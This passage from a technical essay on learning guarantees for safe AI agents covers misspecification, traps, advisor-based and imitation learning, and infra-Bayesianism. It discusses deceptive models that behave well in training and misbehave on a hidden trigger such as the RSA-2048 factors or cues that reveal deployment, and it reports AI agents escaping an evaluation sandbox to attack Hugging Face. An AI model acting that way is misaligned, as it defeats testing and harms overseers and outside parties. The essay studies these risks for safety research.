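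Realizability can fail even when the data are representative. Suppose small solvent leaks have always reached the river, as often in the logs as in later use, but every hypothesis the controller can form attributes a fall in chlorine to dirt. The controller will then mistake every leak for dirt, even though the data distribution has not shifted.

Richer hypotheses would help with solvent, but there are reasons to think that realizability fails for any agent that must run on a real computer. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy explains that a learner can usually come close to the best average performance only if it can find a good policy for each of its hypotheses with feasible computation. That usually means the hypotheses must be feasible to simulate, and there is no reason to expect the true environment to be so simple. Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose a factory upstream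 times its discharges by predicting when the controller will take samples. To model the factory exactly, the controller would have to model the factory's model of the controller, and so on without end. Game theorists call this the "grain of truth" problem. One proposed solution gives all the agents access to the same idealized device for answering questions about one another. But someone would have to coordinate the agents' designs, as Kosoy notes, and the factory has no reason to cooperate.

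Theorists have a well-developed account of prediction and classification without realizability. Results such as the bound for imperfect hypotheses and the regret bound for the forecaster compare the learner with the best available rule, whether or not that rule is true. Kosoy considers this problem much less well understood for agents whose actions change what they see next. Such a guarantee also offers little protection to a town if its controller has no good rule for solvent.

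### What more data does when every hypothesis is false

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are wrong, its posterior probability concentrates on those closest to the truth, provided the observations are independent and some technical conditions hold. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, the average of ln(true probability/predicted probability) over the data. Cosma Shalizi (2009) extended this result to dependent observations and much larger hypothesis classes, again under conditions on the process and the prior.

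The nearest hypothesis may be perfectly good, but the divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts typical data, not how much harm its errors do. Suppose solvent leaks into the river on one day in 2,000, and the controller has only two hypotheses. The storm hypothesis describes ordinary days perfectly, but gives the readings on a leak day one hundredth of their true probability. The solvent hypothesis describes leak days perfectly, but a small error about river chemistry makes it give each ordinary day's readings 1 per cent less than their true probability. Averaged over all days, the storm hypothesis has a divergence of ln(100)/2,000, or about 0.0023 per day, while the solvent hypothesis has one of about 0.0100. After sixty years, with about eleven leaks on record, the expected evidence favours the storm hypothesis by a factor of more than 10^73, and another sixty years of data would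 square that factor.

If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose half of all storms muddy the river, but the controller's only hypotheses are that one third do and that two thirds do. Each storm that muddies the river doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each storm that doesn't halves them. After 10,000 storms, the counts of the two kinds typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1, for one of the false hypotheses. Later the other kind of storm will take the lead, and the odds will come to favour the other hypothesis just as strongly.

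Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) found a more surprising failure in ordinary curve fitting. Their statistical model assumed that measurement noise was equally large everywhere, but in their simulated data some points were noisy and others were exact. The correct curve was among the candidates, and only the assumption about noise was wrong. Yet as the sample grew, the Bayesian learner shifted its weight to increasingly complex and inaccurate curves. This could happen because a weighted mixture of bad curves may predict the data better than any one of them does, so the update favours keeping several bad curves. Their remedy was to make each observation count for less in the update, by an amount estimated from the data.

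In all these cases Bayesian updating compares the hypotheses only with one another, so it does not reveal when all of them are bad. An engineer who compared the storm hypothesis directly with the record might notice that it had assigned the readings on eleven days probabilities a hundred times too low. That would give her a reason to look for a new hypothesis, which updating on the old ones would not have done.

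### Kosoy and Hubinger on synthetic worlds

A designer could try to avoid misspecification by training a system on an enormous variety of artificial worlds. Kosoy and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (commenting as evhub) argued about this in the comments on a post by michaelcohen (2021), *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presented an algorithm that imitates a person and asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. Hubinger was worried about deceptive models, which behave well in training because they have inferred that this serves some other goal, and pursue that goal once they are in use.

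Kosoy suggested training a predictor on computer-generated worlds drawn from a prior that favours simple programs with limited computing needs. In every world the predictor can either give probabilities for the possible outcomes or decline and ask the user. Asking earns 0, and predicting earns

1 − (1 − δ) · max over i of (p_i + ε)/(q_i + ε)

where p_i is the predicted probability of outcome i and q_i is its true probability, which the designers know because they made the world. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while complete confidence in something impossible costs about 90. A predictor that does well on this score will therefore ask whenever it is seriously unsure. Kosoy said that the formula was probably not quite right, but that something in this direction might work.

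Her case for safety has four premises:

1. The designers draw n synthetic worlds independently from the prior.
2. The real world is, for the purposes of the proof, one more draw from the same prior.
3. Nothing in the predictor's observations therefore marks the real world as different in kind from the synthetic ones.
4. The predictor runs in every synthetic world for as long as it will run in the real one, and it does not fail.

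The chance of failure in the real world is therefore of order 1/n. If n + 1 worlds are drawn in the same way, a lone failure is equally likely to fall in any of them, so the chance that the predictor fails only in the last one is at most 1/(n + 1). With a thousand worlds this is below one in a thousand. The argument holds only for worlds that the designers did not use to select the predictor, for the same reason that an engineer can't apply the 3/n rule to training data. Kosoy acknowledged that running the predictor for so long in so many worlds would take a prohibitive amount of computation, but pointed out that this amount does not grow exponentially.

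Hubinger first objected that training a network on a reward does not guarantee that the network will pursue that reward. Kosoy replied that the designers could measure its performance and compare it with the theoretical optimum. Hubinger then turned to the fourth premise, arguing that a deceptive model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers can't produce the factors, so the model would pass every test. He thought many tests could deal with a model that misbehaves at random, but not with one that misbehaves only under a condition like this. He called the existence of a correct model in the search space "cold comfort" if training finds a deceptive one first.

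This objection works only if the condition is more likely in the real world than in the synthetic ones, which the second premise rules out. Kosoy asked how the model could distinguish the real world from the synthetic ones. Hubinger answered that practical systems process text from the internet, from which they can work out the year, whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, and how closely people are watching them. Kosoy reminded him that her predictor would train only on synthetic data. They then debated whether such a predictor could compete with systems trained in the ordinary way.

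Kosoy argued that if a competitive algorithm produces a deliberately false prediction, then somewhere in its computation it represents the prediction as false, so another algorithm of similar power could use that information to abstain. Hubinger doubted that training would find this second algorithm. He compared two agents that differ only in their goals. He argued that nearly any goal, even one with a very short description, can lead a deceptive agent to behave well in training, whereas an honest agent needs a full description of what people want. He also thought that successful networks exploit regularities of the actual world that a general prior over programs would lack. Kosoy replied that designers could build those regularities into the prior, and that the comparison of goals explained misbehaviour after a distribution shift, whereas her proposal involved no such shift.

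Hubinger called that a fair objection, but still thought it was probably impossible to stop any competitive system from telling whether it was being trained or used. Kosoy then suggested that he was really denying realizability. She explained that in a Bayesian setting, realizability means that the bounds scale with the prior probability of the true environment, so one can reason as though that environment had been drawn from the prior. Hubinger agreed that, by that definition, "that's where the difficulty is", and said he would seriously question whether the assumption applies in practice.

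Kosoy and Hubinger agreed about which premise the argument depends on, but they still disagreed about whether it is true. Kosoy's proposal assumes realizability, meaning that the prior contains the real world. Because the designers sample the training worlds from that same prior, realizability also serves as the assumption that use resembles training. If the real world contains the whole internet and the prior almost never generates anything like it, the model Hubinger describes can distinguish the real world from training.

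The dependence on prior probability also weakens the guarantee more than the figure of 1/n suggests, because that figure is an average over worlds. Suppose W is the total prior weight of the worlds enough like ours for the predictor to behave as it would here. As with average regret, the limit for those worlds alone is the average divided by their weight, or 1/(nW). If it takes 100 bits to single out such worlds, W is about 10^−30, and a thousand successful runs give no protection. Elsewhere in the comments on michaelcohen's post, Christiano doubted that any prior people write down would match their real one closely enough. Kosoy expected a good enough match, since reasonable choices of programming language give similar weights to the same hypotheses. In that theory, however, "similar" means equal up to a constant factor, and a constant of 2^100 would make this bound useless.

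### What an agent that copes with change must have learned

Two theorems by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind limit how well a system can cope with new conditions without an accurate model of the world. If a system could cope without one, the accuracy of its hypotheses would matter less.

The first, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns a single decision whose payoff also depends on features of the environment that the decision doesn't influence. The shifts in the environment include every change that resets one feature as a function of its old value, and all random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred, and no single response is best under all of them. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all problems of this kind, anyone who knows the payoffs and the agent's best responses under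 all these shifts can reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the payoff. If the agent's responses are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

The method is to find the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. The losses are the same as before, 95 for adding chlorine during a spill and 5 for shutting the intake on an ordinary day, so shutting the intake becomes the better choice when the probability of a spill passes 5 per cent. An experimenter tells the controller that she will cause a spill with probability q and otherwise leave the river alone. If the controller switches to shutting the intake at q = 0.04, then 0.04 + 0.96p = 0.05, where p is the natural probability of a spill, so p is about 1 per cent. The behaviour of a controller that chooses correctly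 for every value of q therefore encodes p.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The environment must have finitely many states, which the agent can observe, and fixed transition probabilities, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent has to succeed at every goal composed of up to n parts with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. An experimenter can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

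√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

She does this by offering the agent a choice between goals such as "this outcome happens at most k times in n attempts" and "it happens more than k times", and noting the k at which the agent's preference switches. An agent that handles only one-step goals need not contain such a model.

For an event with probability 0.1, the error is at most about 0.04 when the goals have 101 parts and the agent is perfect. For a leak with probability 1 in 2,000, the permitted error is larger than the probability itself until the goals have about 4,000 parts, so with fewer parts a reconstructed model could give leaks zero probability and still be consistent with the theorem. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible damage.

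Both theorems assume that the agent performs well and derive facts about its model. Under their conditions, a designer who wants good performance across all these shifts or goals needs an agent with an accurate model. For example, a system without an accurate model of solvent will fail under some shift that involves solvent, if the right response depends on that model. But the theorems do not show that training on any particular data produces such an agent, so they cannot replace the assumption that links the logs to the future.

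### The charge that such bounds are circular

If every guarantee rests on an unproved assumption about the world, one might conclude that none gives any assurance about the future. Kim and Kang (2026) defend a similar view in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*. By their definition, a machine has learned a true probability only if its estimates converge to that probability and the machine can prove that they do. The proof may use mathematics and the recorded data, but no general assumption about how the data arose. They call the framework hybrid because one system of deduction handles both mathematical and empirical premises.

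The assumption that data are drawn independently from one distribution fails Kim and Kang's test because it goes further than any finite record can show. They also call it circular when the target is a probability. The standard bounds concern how often a forecast is wrong, but a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain sees only whether it rains, not the true probability. To check the forecast by counting, she has to group days with the same true probability, which is what she was trying to learn.

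Kim and Kang are right that the record can't prove the assumption, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports them. Their charge of circularity is much weaker. Suppose it rained on 3,000 of 10,000 days, and assume that the days are independent and share one unknown probability of rain. Hoeffding's inequality then puts that probability within about 1.4 percentage points of 30 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate of 30 per cent comes from the record, not the assumption, and a different record would have given a different estimate. Kim and Kang can still call this circular, because their definition covers any derivation that needs a general claim about the target as a premise. In the ordinary sense of the word, the argument is conditional, not circular, and its conclusion is as credible as its premise.

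Some guarantees, such as the forecaster's regret bound, require no assumption about how the data arose. Kim and Kang set these results apart because the forecaster sees every loss, whereas nobody sees a true probability. The distinction is fair, but losses are what matter to the plant. The bound's main weakness is that it compares the forecaster only with the rules on the list, all of which may be bad.

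Kim and Kang's example of successful learning shows how demanding their standard is. They consider the probability of a sentence in an ideal corpus containing everything people have said or written up to some date. A machine with the whole corpus can count occurrences and prove its answer correct. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover a sentence that has never occurred. Similarly, the plant's operators can be certain how many days were cloudy in the past six years, but by this standard they can have no assurance about tomorrow. Kim and Kang accept that the usual bounds are highly valuable in practice for estimating how much data a system needs. But an engineer choosing between two controllers needs to compare how well each is supported, and their definition does not provide degrees of support.

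*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a companion paper by Kang and Kim (2026), applies the idea to testing. One successful attack proves that a program is unsafe, but the claim that it is safe covers every possible input, so passing tests on only some inputs cannot prove it. The paper adds a result based on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Under mild conditions, any automatic search for attacks that gives up after a computable number of attempts will wrongly pass infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses what to try. The result applies to procedures meant for all programs, and people can still prove particular programs safe.

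Kang and Kim conclude that a clean test record guarantees nothing about a system's next input. That is too strong if the next input comes from the same source as the tests, because the 3/n rule then gives a useful limit on the failure rate, but it is about right if an adversary picks the input. Their main example is the breach of July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape. They were searching for a way out, so the earlier tests were not a representative sample of what they would try.

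Kang and Kim recommend proving a system safe before deploying it, but they don't claim that this removes the risk. The software that checks the proof must be sound, and they report that the makers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, recently fixed flaws that let it accept invalid proofs. The mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent, and the formal definition of safety must match what people mean by safety. The mathematical description must also match the deployed system, and no proof within that description can establish that it does. A proof that the plant's controller never orders more than a safe dose protects the town only if the valve delivers the dose ordered.

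## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner that is wrong about its world can usually find out by acting and watching the result. If the plant's controller sets the chlorine too low, it loses some reward and corrects the dose. But if too much coagulant would permanently clog the filters, the controller can't learn this by experiment without ruining them. Such an action, which permanently loses a large part of all future value, is called a trap.

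*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines such mistakes precisely. A reward n steps ahead gets the weight γ^n, with γ slightly below 1, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The total is scaled so that earning the maximum reward at every step is worth 1. An action is a trap if the value it loses, compared with the best action available, does not shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. If the controller looks six years ahead, or 316,000 decisions, an hour of bad water spoils six decisions and loses at most 0.002 per cent of the value, and this share shrinks as the horizon grows. But if an action leaves the filters able to pass only half the water from then on, it loses half the value at any horizon, so it is a trap.

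An irreversible change is a trap only if it causes a loss of value. Kosoy gave this criterion in the 2018 discussion of Kosoy's agenda, in reply to Taylor. Taylor had first taken a trap to be a set of states that an agent cannot leave, and objected that the second law of thermodynamics would then put traps everywhere. Under Kosoy's criterion, the plant cannot recover the diesel it burns in its backup generator, but burning it is not a trap if it keeps the pumps running. An end that no policy can avoid, such as the heat death of the universe, does not count as a loss, because the best policy also reaches it.

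### Two buttons

Kosoy's example in that discussion is a panel with two buttons, A and B. One sends the agent to Heaven and the other to Hell. The agent can only find out which is which by pressing one, and if it presses neither within a minute, it goes to Hell anyway. Button A leads to Heaven in world X, and button B does in world Y. The agent then receives a reward of 1 at every step forever in Heaven, or 0 in Hell.

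Suppose a policy presses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Its regret per step is 1 − p in world X and p in world Y. These add up to 1, so for every p

max(1 − p, p) ≥ 1/2

Letting the minute run out makes things worse. Over T steps, every policy therefore has a regret of at least T/2 in one of the two worlds, so its average regret per step there is at least one half, however long it runs. Both worlds are easy to compute, and adding more worlds to a class cannot lower its worst-case regret. So no regret bound that shrinks towards zero per step can hold for all computable environments. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would have no information about which world it is in when it has to choose.

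World X alone is easy to learn, since the policy "press A" has no regret there, and World Y alone is just as easy with "press B". The difficulty comes from having both worlds in one class. If a fair coin inside the panel instead decides which button leads to Heaven, there is only one world, and the regret is zero because even the best policy goes to Hell half the time. Kosoy noted that whether there is a trap can therefore depend on which uncertainty the designer treats as the agent's ignorance and which as chance in the world.

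Most regret bounds for learning agents avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some assume there are no traps, as Kosoy explains. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to its starting state after each one or compare it with the best it could still do from its current state. By that last standard, an agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, is performing perfectly. An algorithm can therefore try everything and still satisfy this sort of guarantee. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run, in fully general environments, must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

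### Whether our world is kind to learners

Taylor proposed keeping both worlds, giving up the bound and relying on one well-chosen prior, because optimality across a class "can't apply to civilization-level steering problems". Kosoy replied that she worried an agent that does well only on average may do badly in our world, and that a pessimistic prior can keep it from learning that the prior is wrong.

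Even a small probability of ruin can stop the controller from trying a better action. Suppose it earns 0.90 per step now and would earn 0.91 with a higher dose of coagulant, unless the higher dose ruins the filters and leaves it with nothing. It will never try the dose if it gives ruin a probability above 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 per cent. Kosoy also suspected, without proof, that no feasible algorithm comes close to the best average performance for classes with traps, although such algorithms exist for classes that an agent can learn.

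She thought some optimism had served people well. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to proceed. As far as she knew, people had seriously worried about this only with the atomic bomb, which Edward Teller feared might ignite the atmosphere, and decades later with a particle collider. By then physicists knew enough to name a specific danger. This record is weaker evidence for optimism than it seems, because nobody would have survived to report an experiment that destroyed the world.

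Kosoy drew from this history an assumption that might replace the missing bound. She imagined a sequence of learners, each more powerful than the one before, such as evolution, then humanity, then an individual or small group, then perhaps an advanced AI. The assumption is that evolution rarely falls into traps, and that once each learner has run for long enough, the next one, starting from what the earlier learners found out, also rarely falls into traps. Evolution has never produced a gene that wiped out all life, and until recently no small group of people could have led all of humanity into a trap.

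Taylor did not believe that our world is like this. Most species have gone extinct, and she would not count a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity as acceptable because the survivors could rebuild. She gave chlorofluorocarbons (the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer) and nuclear war as examples of dangers that people had handled by understanding them. She argued that nobody can fully explore the present layer, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that she meant the opposite, since people already know from earlier layers that nuclear war is a bad idea. She also pointed out that governments acted on chlorofluorocarbons only after some damage was visible, so that example does not help with a danger that people must handle correctly the first time.

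Taylor then applied the objection to posterior sampling, an algorithm Kosoy had mentioned, which repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. If such an agent gives a probability of 5 per cent to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be good, it has a 5 per cent chance of starting one each time it draws. Unless other evidence lowers that probability, a war becomes more likely than not within 14 draws. Kosoy suggested giving less weight to hypotheses under which the agent's existing policy does badly, which would presumably eliminate this one, and she sketched an equation for an "optimistic" prior. Taylor called it a hack, because it assumes that the world is benign in general and not in the particular ways we have reason to expect. An optimistic prior also does not help with the two buttons, because nothing would make the agent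 settle on the right world rather than the wrong one.

Kosoy admitted that the layered assumption may also be empty. Whenever some algorithm can learn a class, one can call that algorithm the first learner, which makes the assumption true by definition. The assumption has content only if something restricts the first learner, such as a limit on its computing power.

Taylor and Kosoy came closest to agreeing on a list of physical reasons why people can avoid many traps. Taylor proposed, among other things, that effects are mostly local, that disturbances die away, and that many agents act independently. Kosoy observed that this makes the world roughly reversible for humanity as a whole, provided that nobody applies too much optimization power. The assumption of reversibility is therefore good for weak agents and gets worse as they become stronger. If one town's controller ruins its filters,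 the next town can send water, but if every town runs the same controller and each one makes the same mistake, no town can help.

### Delegating to an advisor

If the agent cannot learn about a trap by trial, someone who already knows about it can supply the knowledge. In delegative reinforcement learning, the algorithm of Kosoy's 2019 paper, an agent may hand any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place while the agent watches. The advisor must satisfy two conditions. It never takes an action that is a trap, and in every state it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than some ε. The algorithm works as follows:

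1. The agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor would act in each state.
2. At the start of every interval of a fixed length, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights, and adopts the best policy for it.
3. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still holds. If the advisor might take that action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the advisor would never take it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
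4. It updates the weights on everything it sees, including the advisor's choices, and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes only actions that pass the check in the third step for the rest of the interval, and delegates when no action passes. The check protects the agent because a sane advisor never takes an action that is a trap. The protection lasts as long as the true hypothesis is among those the agent still holds.

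In the two-button example, the agent has two hypotheses. Either A is Heaven and the advisor presses A, or B is Heaven and the advisor presses B. Suppose the agent samples the first hypothesis and plans to press A. Under the second, the advisor would never press A, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses the right button and the regret is zero. The impossibility proof still holds for an agent without an advisor, but this agent learns from the advisor's choice without pressing a button itself.

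The agent can also do much better than its advisor. An advisor who chooses at random among safe actions satisfies both conditions if ε is small enough, and an agent that always delegated to this advisor would do no better than the advisor does. The agent can instead use the advisor only to learn which actions are safe, then work out the best safe policy itself.

Kosoy proved that the regret in every hypothesis, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most a constant times

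[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

where |A| is the number of actions and t measures how costly a mistake can be when it is not fatal. A horizon sixteen times as long halves this bound, while the number of delegations roughly doubles. The result is important because it needs neither resets nor a world without traps, but it is a long way from practical use. With a hundred hypotheses, ten possible doses, an ε of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the bound stays vacuous until the horizon reaches about 10^14 decisions. At six decisions an hour, that is more than a billion years.

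The condition that the advisor never takes a trap is also very strict. The agent treats any action that the advisor has a positive probability of taking as approved. If a tired operator would ruin the filters once in a million shifts, and every hypothesis allows for this, the algorithm permits the agent to ruin them on purpose. Kosoy's 2018 agenda lists a version for advisors with a small error rate as future work.

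### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would act. The agent therefore needs hypotheses only about that person and does not model the environment at all. This kind of algorithm started the argument between Kosoy and Hubinger about synthetic worlds.

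The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose there are two leading models of an operator. One gives probability 0.9 to adding chlorine and 0.1 to shutting the intake, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest values are 0.2 and 0.1, so the imitator adds chlorine with probability 0.2, shuts the intake with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7. If each model gave probability 1 to a different action, the imitator would always ask.

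As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. In particular, it never does on its own what the demonstrator would never do. If the true model has prior weight w, it stays among the leading models for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it leads to more questions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over the imitator's whole life, have an expected total of at most

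|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

The total is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely.

In a small simulation, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 models of her and an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client's request, it asked for her help roughly 487 times per run, and no client left. With equal prior weights, the theorem would have allowed a total of about 2 × 10^50, so the algorithm did far better here than its guarantee.

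Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of a disaster under the imitator in terms of its probability under the demonstrator. The bound goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does, however bad the disaster could be. But it falls slowly, only with a power of a logarithm. In the restaurant example, it is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6 × 10^19), which in practice means events she would never cause. Cohen and colleagues name the need for a true model of the demonstrator as a main weakness, and admit that this requirement, called realizability, will often fail for real people. They also give no general advice on choosing α without knowing w.

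### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

A different approach drops the Bayesian prior and measures how much a new situation resembles old ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that sees an input at every step and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff for an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, and the product of all the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

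This standard is much stricter than requiring a small average error. A controller that causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 decisions on average has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through six years without one. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret to go to zero as the planned number of steps T grows, while the mentor answers a shrinking share of the questions.

Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For any two inputs x and x′, responding to x with the mentor's action for x′ instead of its action for x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. They proved that under this assumption alone, if the share of inputs on which an agent asks the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even if the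 mentor is perfectly safe.

For example, suppose L = 1 and the inputs from 0 to 1 are divided into 10,000 equal sections, in each of which one of two actions is right. The agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one, so if it has asked about few of them, it has to guess in the rest. A wrong guess is fatal with an average probability of only 1 in 40,000, because the two actions are equally safe at the edges of each section. But over a million steps the agent guesses wrongly about 500,000 times, so its chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million.

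The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of rules "shut the intake when chlorine is below c" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule shuts the intake at the higher of two readings and leaves it open at the lower. Finite VC dimension is enough when the inputs are also not too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even these threshold rules fail.

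The algorithm uses a standard forecasting method to learn the mentor's policy from occasional random questions, which limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The agent also asks before taking an action if the current input is too far from every recorded input where the mentor took that action, which limits the harm each error can do. For inputs with n dimensions, the regret falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

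The plant's controller has four readings, so its regret falls roughly as T^(−1/9), and halving that factor takes 512 times as many decisions. Over six years, with every constant set to 1, the bound on regret is about 3 and therefore vacuous, and the bound on the number of questions exceeds the number of decisions. The exponents get worse with every extra dimension, and a system that reads text or images has thousands of dimensions.

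*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can also earn a high reward in an environment where its actions have lasting effects, a question the 2024 paper left open. The result holds even with infinitely many possible states and no resets. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them, and one run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalization. The proof therefore uses payoffs that represent how likely each action is to lead to various later states, and shows that the agent ends up in states about as good as the mentor's. Total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or T^(9/10) for the plant. This agent only has to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can surpass its advisor, but her bound requires finitely many states and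 hypotheses.

The solvent spill is a hard case for local generalization. It produces nearly the same four readings as a storm but requires a different response, so a controller that measures familiarity by those readings will not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues answer that the input can be any encoding of the situation, and that a suitable encoding would place such cases far apart. At the plant, this might mean adding upstream rainfall as a fifth reading. But somebody would have to realize, before the tanker overturns, that rainfall matters, and the extra dimension would slow the learning further.

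Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act on unfamiliar inputs. The agent's average regret still goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but it cannot if every input is far from anything familiar. Declining also has to be safe, which it may not be if a hospital depends on the plant.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent returns to a Bayesian prior and makes caution part of the reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. If L is 100 and the agent is sure of 0.9 per step, it will try a plan that could yield 1 per step only if it thinks the probability of permanent disaster is below about 0.1 per cent. A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best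 plan falls to −1, and also at random times that become rarer. In the long run, the agent does at least nearly as well as its best mentor at almost every step. Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent's own planning will not cause an event that a sufficiently short program can recognize unless a mentor has caused such an event before. This guarantee does not cover disasters too complicated for so short a program to recognize.

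### Dangers the advisor does not understand

Except for Plaut's agent that declines to act, all of these agents rely on a person for their safety. In 2018 Taylor questioned the assumption that a suitable person exists. An operator may know which doses are safe in the plant as it stands, but an AI can change the plant. Her example was an AI carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, with an advisor who does not know how reactors work. If the AI hands over control halfway, the advisor may do something disastrous despite good intentions. The AI also could not learn which actions are safe by watching such an advisor.

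Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. She added that even if the AI had acted exactly as the advisor would, the advisor would not know the reasoning behind the earlier steps and so could not continue from them. Her solution was a "diary" in which the advisor records as much of this reasoning as possible. The diary is part of the environment, so writing in it is an action like any other, and the AI learns to keep it as the advisor would. An advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how reactors work, so the AI would not build one without first writing the explanation. Taylor said this was essentially transparency, meaning that people can see why a system acts as it does. Kosoy agreed, but thought it useful that transparency would come from the learning method and not require a separate technique.

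The diary is a good idea, but it was only a sketch in that discussion, and Kosoy said she would like to see a formal analysis. The diary requires that writing in it have no side effects on the world and, more seriously, that the advisor can tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible. In theory, the AI writes only what the advisor might write, so it will not lie deliberately if the advisor never does. But its explanations could still contain the kind of honest mistakes that people often make about reactors.

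Kosoy's algorithm also needs an advisor who is ready to act at any moment, which is unrealistic if the AI makes thousands of decisions a second. Letting the advisor take over for longer periods and treating each period as one action would help, but the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the period. If the plant chooses among ten doses six times an hour, there are a million possible sequences of doses for a single hour.

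Taylor suspected that relying on an advisor meant giving up on long-term predictions, because nobody can easily test which of two advisors is right about the distant future. Kosoy replied that the AI could still make such predictions, but would have to rely on human judgment where traps make testing impossible. She acknowledged that an advisor may only shift the problem elsewhere. Children avoid many traps because their parents know about them, and the parents learned from earlier generations, but at some point somebody survived without being told. When a danger is new, such as one from a new kind of reactor or AI, the advisor has no earlier experience of it to draw on and has to work it out in advance.

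## Guarantees from partial descriptions of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, tries to keep guarantees for learning agents without assuming that any of their hypotheses describes the world completely. A hypothesis can be a partial model that constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. One partial model of the plant might be that if the controller shuts the intake, the storage tanks will supply safe water for twelve hours, whatever is in the river. This can be true even if nobody can predict what the river will contain.

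### Choosing by the worst case

An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over the outcomes of each action, while a partial model gives a set of them. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, because an environment that can behave in either of two ways can also switch between them at random. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such sets credal sets, and they have a long history outside AI. If M(a) is the set for action a, and r(a, o) is the reward when outcome o follows, the agent values the action at

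f_M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)]

and chooses the action with the highest value. If M is true, the expected reward is at least this value, whichever member of the set is correct.

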